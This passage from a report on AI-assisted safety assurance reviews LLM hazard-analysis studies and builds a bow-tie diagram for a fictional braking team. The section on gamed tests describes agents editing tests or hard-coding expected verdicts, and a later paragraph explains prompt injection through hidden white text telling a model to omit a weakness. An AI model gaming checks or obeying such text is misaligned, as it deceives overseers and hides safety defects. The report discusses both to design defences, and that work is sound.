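More recent studies have asked models to do larger parts of an analysis. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, valves and sensors of a process plant, and asked for complete HAZOP worksheets. All four models scored above 86% on similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid.

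A worksheet can have a high similarity score and still be mostly wrong. "The valve fails open and pressure rises" and "the valve fails closed and pressure rises" share nearly all their words, but for a given valve one of them may be physically impossible. The volume of output makes this worse. The Gemini model produced the most, averaging 34.3 scenarios per worksheet. At the reported rates, about 7 to 13 of those would be valid, and a reviewer would have to find and discard more than 20 others.

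Lee and colleagues found that the safeguards the models proposed relied much more on procedures, such as instructions to an operator, than on engineered protection. Each proposal may be reasonable by itself, but a plant that adopted them all would depend on people remembering to follow the procedures. A reviewer who checks the worksheet line by line may not notice this pattern.

Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in different activities can combine to cause an accident. Both methods focus on interactions, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole when working alone. The models also failed to follow up on their own earlier outputs. Each step in STPA builds on the one before, from losses to hazards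 to unsafe control actions, so a model that doesn't use its own hazard list can produce commands that look dangerous but aren't linked to any hazard on the list.

Breaking the task into small steps seems to help. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes the German research institute's tool, which turns an engineer's short description of a system into requirements. The engineer corrects these before the tool proposes any hazards. The tool then lists hazards in a fixed format, guided by standard categories, so engineers can quickly remove duplicates and irrelevant entries.

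The abstract *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports a trial of an AI tool on a limited manufacturing example. The hazards it listed were better than those from an off-the-shelf model, and experts spent less effort than in a traditional workshop. But the list was less complete than one that experts made without the tool. This trade-off is awkward for the braking team because missing hazards are the errors its later tests are least able to catch.

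Seldon compared the models with experienced engineers on relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles, and came to a similar view. She considers the models promising for documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but not as a replacement for human expertise.

### Risk ratings that come out wrong

The most informative recent evidence for a car maker is *SAFARI*, published in September 2026. Its 3,000 cases come from hazard workshops in real automotive projects, and all concern one malfunction, unrequested drive force. Each case describes the road, the weather, the speeds and the other road users. The model has to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, then rate exposure, severity and controllability, which together determine the ASIL. Two functional-safety engineers independently reviewed every reference answer. They agreed about 90% of the time, and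 a senior colleague settled the rest.

The benchmark tested nine models, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. It measured the ratings with the macro-F1 score. For each possible rating, precision *P* is the share of cases given that rating that deserved it, and recall *R* is the share of cases deserving it that received it. The two combine into

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

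and the macro-F1 score is the average over all ratings, so that a rare ASIL counts as much as a common one. A perfect result would be 1. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.261 for the ASIL and chose the right one in 41.5% of cases.

A handful of fixed rules did surprisingly well in comparison. For instance, they rated any case involving a pedestrian or cyclist as most severe, and other cases by the difference in speed. The rules scored 0.171 for the ASIL, beating 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. They beat 13 of the 18 on controllability, which is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm.

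Ratings that are too low are more dangerous than ratings that are too high. The category below ASIL A, quality management (QM), requires nothing beyond ordinary good practice under ISO 26262. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the models assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated A, B or C. The share rose to 41.0% when the prompt also included an instruction to write out the reasoning first. Among cases that experts had rated ASIL C, the highest rating in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

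This result is uncomfortable because reviewers would like to have written reasoning. A team that looks only at accuracy could also miss the problem. The highest accuracy in the benchmark, 53.3%, came from a Qwen model told to reason in writing. QM is common in the data, so a model that chooses QM more often can become more accurate while underrating more of the serious cases.

Some errors make the risk look higher than it is. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down at 40 km/h. The experts judged the situation easy to control and assigned ASIL B. The model gave controllability its worst rating, which led to ASIL D. This error would not hurt anyone, but it would create a lot of unnecessary work for the manufacturer, and engineers who see many such ratings may start to discount the others.

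The descriptions of hazardous events are harder to judge. *SAFARI* used another model to grade them against the experts' versions, and on 180 sampled outputs its grades correlated strongly with those of certified engineers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tested models usually scored above 0.9 for covering the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for the logic of the event, meaning the chain of causes and how well it fits the situation. *SAFARI* concludes that models often write plausible hazard narratives, which is somewhat generous given the low logic scores, unless "plausible" means only that the narratives read well.

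In one example, the experts wrote that the car surges forward on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. In the model's version, the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead, with no mention of the slope or the distance. The situation as printed does not mention a slope either, so part of the mismatch may come from the benchmark.

Based on these results, the braking team's engineers should make the ratings without the model. None of the benchmark's cases involves unwanted braking, but the rating scales are the same, and there is no obvious reason why the models would handle them better in unwanted braking cases.

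### Missing hazards and missing doubts

Researchers usually measure omissions by treating an expert's list as complete and counting how much of it the model reproduces. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) did this for defeaters, which are doubts that could undermine a claim in a safety case. They gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two safety cases, one at a time, and asked for every defeater of each claim. One safety case, with 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 defeaters, was a fragment about a small drone's battery.

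GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the experts' defeaters in both cases and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123. This is a good result for an old model with no background information about either system. It also suggested five reasonable doubts about the drone that the experts had not listed. One was that birds might attack it and make it drain its battery dodging them, which does happen to real drones. Some other suggestions, such as doubts about the budget, were far-fetched.

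Some of the defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed required specialist knowledge, but it also had trouble with defeaters that challenged an assumption behind a claim. In the CERN case, the protection system relies on a 10 MHz signal to decide whether the beam may run. The experts asked whether a similar signal could fool the system, but GPT-3.5 did not raise the question of whether this was the right signal to monitor. The missing trailer case is similar, because a hazard list for "the car" rests on the assumption that nothing is attached to it. If current models have the same weakness, a low average miss rate would not be very reassuring, since reviewers may well share the assumptions that the model fails to challenge.

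Another way to estimate omissions does not need a complete list. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, tried the same with defeaters. He used ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to list defeaters for the claims in a report on Hardens, a project about a digital protection system for nuclear plants. If the lists contain *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> defeaters and share *m*, the estimated total is

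*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

Suppose one list has 25 defeaters, the other has 24, and 10 appear on both. Together the models have found 39, the estimated total is 60, and about 21 remain undiscovered. Using his own material, Bloomfield estimated about 70 from a list of 40, and about 30 when he considered only the top 20.

Bloomfield calls the exercise speculative, and his estimates are probably too low. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but models that learned from much of the same text tend to find the same things, which makes the overlap *m* too large and the estimated total *N* too small. Bloomfield also noticed that the models missed the defeater he considered most important. They found the general class it belonged to, but a team that ticks off the class would not learn of the specific problem.

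### Claims that change in translation

An AI tool can also introduce errors into an engineer's correct claim when it summarises, rewords or converts the text, which many teams would regard as clerical work. Bloomfield tested one such conversion. He had Gemini Pro translate 285 real, anonymised claims from safety cases into a simple logical form with a subject, a verb and an object, so that software could reason about how the claims fit together. The model also translated each result back into English for comparison with the original.

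Of the 285 claims, 101 matched directly across the versions, and another 148 kept their meaning with small differences. In the other 36, about 13%, the translation changed the meaning or lost part of it. It typically lost qualifiers. "Socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities", and a clause stating that something was "necessary to support safe operations" disappeared. The logical form has no obvious place for conditions, so some loss is likely however good the model is. In the braking team's safety case, "the car stops before the obstacle on a dry road" could become "the car stops before the obstacle", a much broader claim than the tests support.

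Some translations instead added meaning that was not in the original claims. The claims included headings and fragments without a verb, and the model supplied one. For example, it turned a phrase that began "Periodic review" into a statement that the review is performed. Software that reasons over the claims would then treat the review as actually taking place.

Translating back to English exposed the large losses well, but it can hide an error. Bloomfield gives the example of the fragment "Threat assessment by system architecture". If the model wrongly interprets this as "the assessment is adequate" instead of "the assessment is performed", the return translation will repeat "adequate". The check confirms that the model is consistent with its first reading, and the fragment contains no verb that would contradict that reading.

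The 13% comes from one model and a very simple logical form. Bloomfield recommends that people first pick out headings and complex sentences for manual review, forbid abbreviations that are not in the original, and try a richer notation. Graydon and Lehman show how abbreviations can cause trouble. In a Google search on safety cases for "PES", which presumably meant programmable electronic systems, the AI overview expanded the abbreviation as personal protective equipment and ended by mentioning masks and gloves.

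Models can also invent references. Courts have penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot made up, and a safety case cites many test reports and standards that a reader may not open. None of these safety studies measured how often models invent references. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) offers a partial remedy by linking each generated scenario to real incident reports, which a reviewer can look up. Its scenarios were about as realistic as those from specialised methods without a language model, as measured by similarity to the closest past report. That measure cannot show whether the model would generate a scenario for an accident that nobody has reported yet.

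### Repeated runs and gamed tests

These studies acknowledge variation between runs more often than they measure it. Diemert and Weber recorded only the first answer to each question, Gohar and Lutz mention variation as a limitation, and *SAFARI* lowered the randomness setting on the models that allowed it. Fraunhofer IKS warns that free-form prompts produce inconsistent structure and format. None of this shows how often a hazard appears in one draft but not the next.

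The braking team could find this out with little effort by running its drafting prompt ten times and counting how many drafts contain each hazard. If the trailer case appears in three of the ten, a single draft would miss it about 70% of the time, and merging the drafts would have caught it. This method would not reveal a hazard that is missing from all ten drafts. It also requires every run to come from the same model, which isn't guaranteed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to an analysis tool, lists outputs silently attributed to different model versions as a hazard.

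Errors in verification can also have a cause that the studies above were not designed to detect. Engineers increasingly use agents, which are language models that can run programs and change files on their own. Evaluators have repeatedly caught coding agents passing a test without solving the problem, which looks the same as a genuine pass on a dashboard. For example, agents have edited the test, or written code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answer.

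The braking team could run into this when it repairs the script that rechecks its logs. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make the script work with the new log format, and to stop once it gives the right verdict on 200 old logs. The agent could write the 200 verdicts into the script, or relax the permitted impact speed until every verdict is right. The script would then appear to work, so the team would claim TD1 again and the log sorter would return to TCL1, even though the script no longer checks anything. The team would be more likely to notice if it kept another set of logs that the agent could not read.

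How often agents do this in safety verification is unknown. Rates from programming tests would not transfer directly, because they depend heavily on how hard the task is and whether the agent can change whatever judges its work. The team should document gaming separately from ordinary mistakes, because adding test cases will eventually reveal a careless error but does not help if the agent can see and edit all of them.

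### Why the published scores are hard to reuse

Graydon and Lehman give good reasons not to copy a percentage from a paper into a likelihood column. Of the 14 works on safety cases in their review, eight studied whether the method was effective, and they conclude that none of this demonstrated that it was.

Four works tested the model with a quiz. In one, researchers set 13 knowledge questions and 6 small writing tasks, covering points such as how many elements a notation for safety arguments has and how to draw a goal with two sub-goals. The answers are in manuals available online, so the model may have memorized them. More importantly, a model that knows the notation may still write an unsound safety argument.

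Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce an argument or a set of defeaters that people had already written. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers older than the models' training cut-off, so the model may have been reproducing its training data. The examples were also small and academic, with far less evidence than aviation standards require. Matching the human work shows little if nobody has established that the work was good. Other studies compared models or prompts with one another, which can identify the best of them but can't show whether it is good enough.

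Memorisation could explain GPT-3.5's performance on the CERN half of Gohar and Lutz's experiment. It is a less likely explanation for the drone half, because their own team had recently written that safety case, and GPT-3.5 did about as well on it. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result, although 20 defeaters is a small sample. Graydon and Lehman's question about the right comparison applies to both halves. If models pick up common patterns of doubt, a printed checklist of those patterns might help engineers just as much, and none of the studies here tested one.

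Medical-device researchers have reached similar conclusions from a wider set of papers. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* reviews 90 works on language models in safety engineering, published between 2023 and 2026. Twenty-six of them discuss ideas without a full implementation, and another 38 rely mainly on prompts. The recurring faults are missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and weak measures against the hazards. The review recommends testing on private or newly built examples, and measuring unsupported claims, duplicates and review effort as well as correctness. It also proposes a framework in which every generated item has a link to its source and a record of expert review. The framework is a design and has no performance figures yet.

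*SAFARI* meets part of this standard because its cases come from industrial projects rather than textbooks. The dataset is now publicly available, so future models may train on it, and their scores will be harder to interpret.

The models tested are also older than those now available. Lee and colleagues published in February 2026 but tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Of the studies with figures cited here, only *SAFARI* used models from 2026, and more capable ones have come out since. None of these studies reran an old experiment with a new model, so we can't tell from them how much of the 59% error rate on water heaters remains. Quoting that figure against a current tool would be a mistake, but so would assuming that progress has removed the problem, since recent models rated car hazards poorly.

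Old results may also stay relevant for longer in regulated industries. In July 2026, the National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* described the use of generative AI to write a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis inside the US government's cloud. The limited choice of models there held back performance. A team in this position needs evidence about the model it is allowed to use, which may be a generation or two behind the latest.

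### Error types and the strength of the evidence

The table lists causes that a team can reuse in its own documentation. "Moderate" means more than one study measured the error or something close to it. "Limited" means there is one relevant measurement, and "indirect" means the error is known from other work or from description, without a rate for safety analysis. No entry is rated "strong", which would require several studies of current models on real projects. The percentages come from the tools studied and can't be used as likelihoods for other tools. A team with no measurements of its own can accurately record the likelihood only as "unknown".

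| Error type | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | GPT-3.5 missed 17 of 123 defeaters (Gohar and Lutz); a structured tool found fewer hazards than experts alone (*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*) | Moderate that it happens; rate unknown |
| False statement | Errors in 46 of 78 answers (Diemert and Weber); 19–37% of HAZOP scenarios valid (Lee and colleagues); 15–41% of ASIL A–C cases rated QM (*SAFARI*) | Moderate; includes 2026 models |
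| Invented reference | Known from legal work; no count in these safety studies | Indirect |
| Lost qualifier | Meaning altered or lost in 36 of 285 real claims (Bloomfield) | Limited; one model and one notation |
| Inconsistent rerun | Drifting structure and format (Fraunhofer IKS); no rate for hazards that come and go | Indirect |
| Gamed test | Known from coding agents; no rate for safety verification | Indirect |

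## How is a bow-tie diagram drawn up for AI-assisted assurance?

Unlike a list of possible errors, a bow-tie diagram shows which ones a team has under control, because it sets each cause beside the measures that should stop it. The top event is in the middle. Each cause has its own line leading in from the left, and the consequences branch out to the right, so the drawing looks like a bow tie. Preventive controls are drawn across the lines on the left, and recovery controls across those on the right.

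The oil, gas and chemical industries use the method most, and aviation uses it too. Its terms vary, and many guides call a cause a threat and a control a barrier. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute published *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018) to standardise both the terms and the method.

### The steps in order

*Bowtie elements*, a guide from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), divides the work into eight steps. The team defines the hazard and the top event, then adds causes, consequences, preventive controls, recovery controls, the conditions that weaken a control, and the measures against those conditions. A pipeline case study in the book by CCPS and the Energy Institute puts consequences before causes, which makes little difference. It also adds two useful steps at the end, recording details such as each control's owner and reviewing the whole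 diagram.

**Hazard.** The hazard should be an activity or condition that people normally keep under control, not a failure. The braking team's reliance on its AI tool fits this description.

Accepting a bad claim into the assurance record works well as the top event because it comes neither too early nor too late. If the top event were "the model writes something wrong", every imperfect draft would count as a loss of control, even one that an engineer corrected a minute later. If it were "the car brakes hard while towing", there would be almost no time to recover. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017), which summarises guidance from Britain's professional body for ergonomics, lists top events that come too close to the injury as a common fault.

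Each cause in the diagram must be specific enough for someone to design a control against it. For example, "the draft hazard list leaves out a hazard" meets this test, while "AI error" is too vague.

McLeod and Randle object to the habit of drawing human error as a cause. In their example, a crane is about to lift a load that exceeds its capacity. The excessive load is the cause, the planning and lifting procedure is the control, and a mistake by the driver is one of several things that can defeat the procedure. In the same way, the braking team's diagram should show a reviewer's tiredness as a weakness of the review, because tiredness does not put a false claim into the draft. The team can then ask how to make the review work even when a reviewer is tired, which is more productive than telling reviewers to make fewer mistakes.

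The **consequences** should be specific outcomes, because a measure that prevents an injury may do nothing to stop the same false claim from spreading to another project.

**Controls.** The team puts preventive and recovery controls on the lines in the order in which they would act.

A **degradation factor** is a condition that weakens a control, such as a deadline that shortens a review. *Bow Tie Methodology*, from the Australian military's aviation safety authority (DASA), recommends adding these factors sparingly, to highlight real problems. It identifies them as conditions that act on a control and cannot cause the top event themselves. Measures such as reserving time for reviews, which protect a control from a degradation factor, are called safeguards.

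McLeod and Randle want every control to have an owner, who is rarely the person carrying it out. The owner needs enough authority to keep the control working, for example by refusing to let a late project skip it. The control must also be testable, and the team should be able to trace it to a requirement in the company's management system.

### What counts as a control

Teams tend to put everything they do for safety on the diagram. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper about the book of the same name, shows a drilling contractor's bow-tie with 20 preventive and 32 recovery controls. A diagram like this can convince managers that an accident is impossible. The book requires every control to be effective, independent and auditable, which usually leaves one to five preventive controls per cause.

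- An effective preventive control can stop the cause by itself if it works as designed. An effective recovery control can stop the harm or greatly reduce it.
- An independent control still works when the cause has occurred and the other controls on the same line have failed. DASA gives the example of a system that needs engine power, which is no protection against engine failure.
- An auditable control leaves enough evidence for someone to check that it exists and performs as expected.

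A control is "effective" if it could work, and how often it does is a separate question. For example, a second engineer's hazard list can stop an omission because the engineer may think of the trailer, but sometimes the engineer will not.

Johnson and colleagues also require that an active control detect a problem, decide what to do and act. An emergency shutdown valve is only part of a control, because something else has to measure the pressure and signal the valve to close. Likewise, a dashboard that displays the model's version number can detect a change, but unless someone or something decides that the change matters and stops the batch, the team will still accept the sorted logs.

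"Engineers are trained" fails the rule as written, because training does not stop any particular false claim. It also affects nearly every control, so adding it to each line would make every line look better protected than it is. An auditor could confirm that people attended a course, but not that the course stopped an error. Training is a safeguard for the controls that depend on it. Johnson and colleagues group competence, audits and maintenance programmes with it, and would leave most of them to the company's management system.

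"A human is in the loop" does not describe an action. The phrase could mean an engineer who recalculates every result or a manager who signs the last page. It does not specify what the person compares the output with, what counts as a mismatch, or whether the person can reject the output. If the review starts from the model's own draft, it may not be independent of the cause. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), from the UK's Government Communications, adds that human oversight is difficult without enough time, relevant expertise, and the authority or confidence to challenge the output.

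According to McLeod and Randle, a description of human performance should state what starts the task, what the person does and when the task is complete. The braking team could therefore write:

After the model drafts a claim about a test result, a test engineer opens the raw log before reading the model's summary, works out the impact speed and compares it with the claim. The engineer rejects any claim that doesn't match in the record system, which accepts no claim without this check. Every quarter, the safety manager inserts ten false claims and counts how many the engineer rejects.

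This version can stop a false claim, uses evidence the model did not produce, and can be tested. The manager can also see from it how much work the control involves, which "a human is in the loop" leaves out.

### Preferring controls that depend less on people

Controls that meet all three criteria can still differ in how much they rely on people's attention. The hierarchy of controls used in occupational safety puts eliminating the hazard first, followed by substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls such as guards, administrative controls such as procedures, and finally protective equipment.

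The first four levels apply to AI tools quite naturally:

| Level | Braking team's version |
|---|---|
| Elimination | Engineers assign severity ratings without the model |
| Substitution | An ordinary script sorts the logs whose verdict depends only on a measured speed |
| Engineering control | The record system blocks any claim whose source is missing |
| Administrative control | A second engineer reviews the claim |

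Protective equipment has no obvious counterpart in AI-assisted assurance. Teams often start with administrative controls because adding a reviewer to a form takes almost no effort at first. The higher levels of the hierarchy of controls take more work to set up, but a script keeps applying the same check after a reviewer's attention would have slipped. Substitution is especially worth considering for log sorting, since much of that work may not need a language model.

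Nobody can write a script that recognises every missing hazard, so the team will still depend on people to find them. In an article on human control of autonomous systems, the University of York argues that assurance has to cover the effectiveness and reliability of the human controls as well as the system's properties. For the braking team, this means testing its reviewers' procedure as thoroughly as its software.

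### A bow-tie for the braking team

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends bow-ties to companies developing highly capable AI because the diagrams are simple and focus on controls. It also cites a 2022 bow-tie by Chin on the deployment of a harmful AI system. Both concern danger from the AI product, whereas the braking team needs to control how it uses a tool.

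The bow-tie below is an invented example for the fictional team. Its controls are proposals and have no track record as a set. The approved tasks are drafting the hazard list and sorting the test logs.

**Hazard:** engineers rely on an AI tool's output as grounds for safety claims about automatic emergency braking.

**Top event:** the team accepts a false, incomplete or unsupported safety claim into the assurance record.

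**Left side: causes and preventive controls**

| Cause | Preventive control | Owner | Test | Degradation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft list omits a hazard | Second engineer lists hazards without seeing the draft; a third merges the lists | Functional safety manager | Repeat on an old project with known field problems | Second engineer has already seen the draft |
| Draft list omits a hazard | Analyst pairs every malfunction with every entry in a catalogue of driving situations and adds missing hazards | Head of vehicle safety | Delete five hazards from a copy of a finished list | Catalogue is out of date |
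| Model cites a standard or source that does not exist | Script looks up each cited document and blocks the claim if it finds none | Document controller | Insert ten false references | Frequent false alarms lead staff to override the script |
| Model cites a standard or source that does not exist | Engineer attaches the supporting passage; the record system blocks claims without one | Safety case lead | Insert claims with invented passages | Deadline leaves no time to open sources |
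| Input is wrong or out of date | Tool accepts only files that the configuration system lists as current for the project | Configuration manager | Submit an old file and one from another project | Engineers paste in text by hand |
| Input is wrong or out of date | Function's designer compares each line with the current design and rejects mismatches | Chief engineer | Insert lines based on the previous design | Designer has moved to another project |
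| Supplier changes the model, which then misfiles failed tests | Script runs known failures through the sorter before each batch and stops the batch if it misses one | Test manager | Substitute a weaker model | Known failures no longer resemble new ones |
| Supplier changes the model, which then misfiles failed tests | Script recalculates impact speed in every log marked as passed and blocks failures | Test tools lead | Add late-braking logs marked as passed | Log format changes |
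| Unchanged model files a failed test as passed | Same impact-speed script | Test tools lead | As above | Log format changes |
| Unchanged model files a failed test as passed | Record system holds any "passed" log for which the test driver noted late braking | Head of test track | Reverse the verdict on ten such logs | Drivers leave the notes blank |
| Manipulated document contains hidden instructions to the model | Converter gives the model only the text visible on the page | IT security lead | Submit a file with white text on white | Instruction is in visible small print |
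| Manipulated document contains hidden instructions to the model | Engineer who did not use the tool compares the output with the original document and rejects mismatches | Supplier quality manager | Alter five entries | Document is too long to read closely |
| Engineer uses the model for unapproved severity ratings, and one is too low | Tool offers only the approved tasks, with no free-text prompt | Tool administrator | Try to request a rating | Engineers use another chatbot |
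| Engineer uses the model for unapproved severity ratings, and one is too low | Second engineer rates each hazard from scratch; the record system holds any that differ | Functional safety manager | Insert ratings that are too low | Second engineer asks the same model |

**Right side: consequences and recovery controls**

The three consequences are:

- *Injury:* unsafe braking hurts someone on the road.
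- *Recall:* the manufacturer has to recall cars it has already sold.
- *Reuse:* engineers copy the false claim into the next car's safety case.

| Recovery control | Consequences it limits | Owner | Test | Degradation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessor writes a hazard list and recalculates verdicts from raw logs, and withholds approval until the team resolves differences | Injury, recall, reuse | Head of assessment | Supply a practice record with known errors | Assessor starts from the team's list |
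| Test drivers try situations outside the plan before sale, and any unsafe result blocks release | Injury, recall | Head of vehicle testing | Give drivers a car with a known braking fault | Manager cuts track time |
| After finding one false claim, the team traces and withdraws related items until it has rechecked them | Reuse; also injury and recall if this happens before sale | Safety case lead | Pick a claim and time a full trace | Provenance record has gaps |
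| Manufacturer monitors sold cars for dangerous braking and remotely limits the function if a pattern appears | Injury | Chair of product safety board | Feed in simulated reports and time the response | Some cars send no data |

The missing trailer case shows how to read one line of the diagram. The model leaves the case out of the draft. The second engineer may add it, and if not, the analyst can still find it by pairing "car towing a trailer" in the catalogue with "brakes hard with nothing in the way". If both controls fail, the team accepts an incomplete list, which is the top event. The assessor's list and the test drivers can still catch the omission before the car goes on sale. After that, it can only be caught by monitoring sold cars, through events that may already have hurt someone. Limiting the braking function also reduces the car's protection against real obstacles.

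The causes need careful wording. The script that looks up references can stop an entirely invented document, but not an invented clause in a real one. If the team widened the cause to cover both, only the engineer's check of the passage would count as a control for the whole cause, and that line of the diagram would need another control.

The preventive controls do not include a fixed model version because the supplier may still change the model without notice. Running known failures through the sorter tests for the effect of a change, whether or not the supplier announces it.

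Hidden instructions may be the cause least familiar to safety engineers. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one body of text, so a sentence in the document can act as an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A supplier who wanted to hide a weakness could add white text with an instruction to omit it. Removing invisible text is only a partial defence, so the other control compares the output with the original document.

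### How much a second check adds

The team now considers giving the model a third task, rewording the 200 claims in the safety case. The team can estimate the effect of two successive checks, but it has to assume how well each one works.

Bloomfield's translation test altered or lost meaning in 36 of 285 claims. At the same rate, about 25 of the team's 200 claims would change:

200 × 36/285 ≈ 25

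Let *d*<sub>1</sub> be the share of altered claims that the first check catches, and *d*<sub>2</sub> the share of the remaining ones that the second check catches. The number left is then

25 × (1 − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>2</sub>)

The detection rates in this table are assumptions chosen for illustration:

| Stage | Second check catches 80% of what is left | Second check catches 40% of what is left |
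|---|---|---|
| After rewording | 25 | 25 |
| After the first check (80%) | 5 | 5 |
| After the second check | 1 | 3 |

A drop from 80% to 40% can occur even when the second reviewer is as good as the first. Suppose 20 of the 25 altered claims are easy to spot and 5 are hard, and each reviewer catches 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. On average, the first reviewer catches 19 easy ones and 1 hard one, which is 80% of the total. Of the five left, four are hard. The second reviewer catches fewer than two of these five, leaving about three, because the first has already caught nearly all the easy ones.

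A different kind of check may work better as the second check, even if it performs worse alone. For example, software could search each reworded claim for missing numbers, units and conditions such as "on a dry road". If it caught half of the easy errors and 80% of the hard ones, it would catch only 14 errors across all 25 claims, or 56%. Used after the first reviewer, however, it would leave between one and two errors, while a second reviewer of the same kind as the first would leave about three. The team should therefore choose the second check based on how well it finds errors that the first one misses.

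The team can replace the assumptions with measurements by inserting known errors and counting how many each check finds. It should also record which errors each check finds, because the totals alone do not show whether the checks miss the same errors. Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 inserted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%, and this range applies only to errors like the inserted ones.

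### Linear chains

The straight lines of a bow-tie suggest that accidents happen one step at a time. Researchers including Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and Erik Hollnagel, who developed FRAM, consider such a model inadequate for complex systems. McLeod and Randle reply that users of the method need not assume anything about how a cause leads to the top event, only that a control can block the path. They add that a team can take its causes from a FRAM analysis, but concede that many users do think of accidents as happening one step at a time.

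This defence is fair, but the diagram still has no place for a feedback loop. Suppose the model's drafts are good for a year, so the manager shortens the reviews. Reviewers with less time report fewer errors, and the manager takes the lower count as a reason to shorten the reviews again. The team can write "short reviews" as a degradation factor, but nothing on the diagram will show that the model's apparent success led to it. STPA focuses on feedback, so it is better suited to finding this problem.

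### Shared causes

The logic of a bow-tie comes from fault trees. A cause leads to the top event only if every control on its line fails, so each extra control seems to reduce the risk substantially. This logic requires the controls to be independent, and *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* warns that many bow-ties do not meet this requirement. Safety culture or management can also link controls that are normally treated as independent.

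The braking team can look for such links by listing the people, software, data and budget each control needs. In its bow-tie, the impact-speed script appears on two lines, so a change in the log format would weaken both at once. Six of the 14 entries on the left depend on an engineer having time to work carefully. Both controls against omitted hazards are among these six, so one tight deadline could disable that whole line. The independent assessor is on the right side of the diagram but may face the same launch date.

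Adding another reviewer under the same manager would help little. The team would do better to update the catalogue of driving situations from accident data before the project starts, and to give someone outside the project the authority to delay acceptance of the hazard list. The diagram does not show these dependencies, so the team should keep the list of them next to it.

### Strength and condition of a control

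A reliable script and a hurried review look the same on a bow-tie diagram. Johnson and colleagues distinguish a control's strength (how well it works in its intended state) from its condition (the state it is in today). They suggest marking condition with green for effective, yellow for partly effective, red for not effective, white for no data and, optionally, black for deactivated. They advise against numerical scores because companies have spent a lot of time on complicated scoring systems that people can manipulate. The colours are a practical way to record condition, but they don't measure strength, so a weak control in perfect condition is marked green.

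Controls can be weaker than their owners believe. The Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis how to guide* (2024), written for Britain's health service, cites a study by Mullins and colleagues of 12 radiotherapy incidents involving the set-up of the treatment site. The study found that none of the individual controls in the clinic's quality-assurance programme would have revealed errors as reliably as expected. In both radiotherapy and safety assurance, people check a plan before anyone acts on it, but the study does not give a failure rate for reviewers of AI output.

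Analysts can learn how controls perform by reading reports of incidents and near misses. Ricketts (2025), in *Enhancing Bowtie Hazard Analysis*, automated this for the fire risk from lithium batteries on aircraft. He marked up reports to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority by hand, noting each control and whether it had worked. He used 1,000 of these reports to train BERT, an older language model, then ran the model on 1,000 battery-related reports and grouped the results.

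X-ray screening appeared to work well because it found batteries in luggage in many of the reports. The forms used to inform captains about dangerous cargo appeared to work poorly, often because they contained wrong information. Ricketts also found controls that the official bow-tie lacked, such as the ice buckets in which cabin crew immerse overheating devices. No control appeared in the reports of passengers crushing phones in their seats. Five safety professionals gave the output an average of 4.2 out of 5 for new insight into how well controls worked, but 3.4 for accuracy.

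The lower score is understandable, since the model had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.41 on test reports. About a third of its findings were wrong, and it missed more than half of what it should have found. Ricketts concludes that a safety professional still has to oversee the results. Even perfect extraction would not produce a failure rate from such reports, because they do not show how often a control worked or failed without anyone reporting it.

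This is a bigger problem for the braking team because an accepted false claim, unlike a battery fire, may have no visible effect for years. The team can collect reports of errors that reviewers caught, and of errors they missed that were found later. For errors that nobody noticed, it has to rely on inserted errors and repeated analyses.

Ricketts also points out that nobody can fully validate a bow-tie, though experience can disprove it. He suggests asking whether people use each control as intended, whether the designers' assumptions were right, whether the control prevents accidents, whether it introduces new dangers, and whether people rely on controls that the diagram omits. The team might learn from the last question, for example, that a test engineer has always checked the strangest logs out of curiosity, and that it would lose this control if she left.

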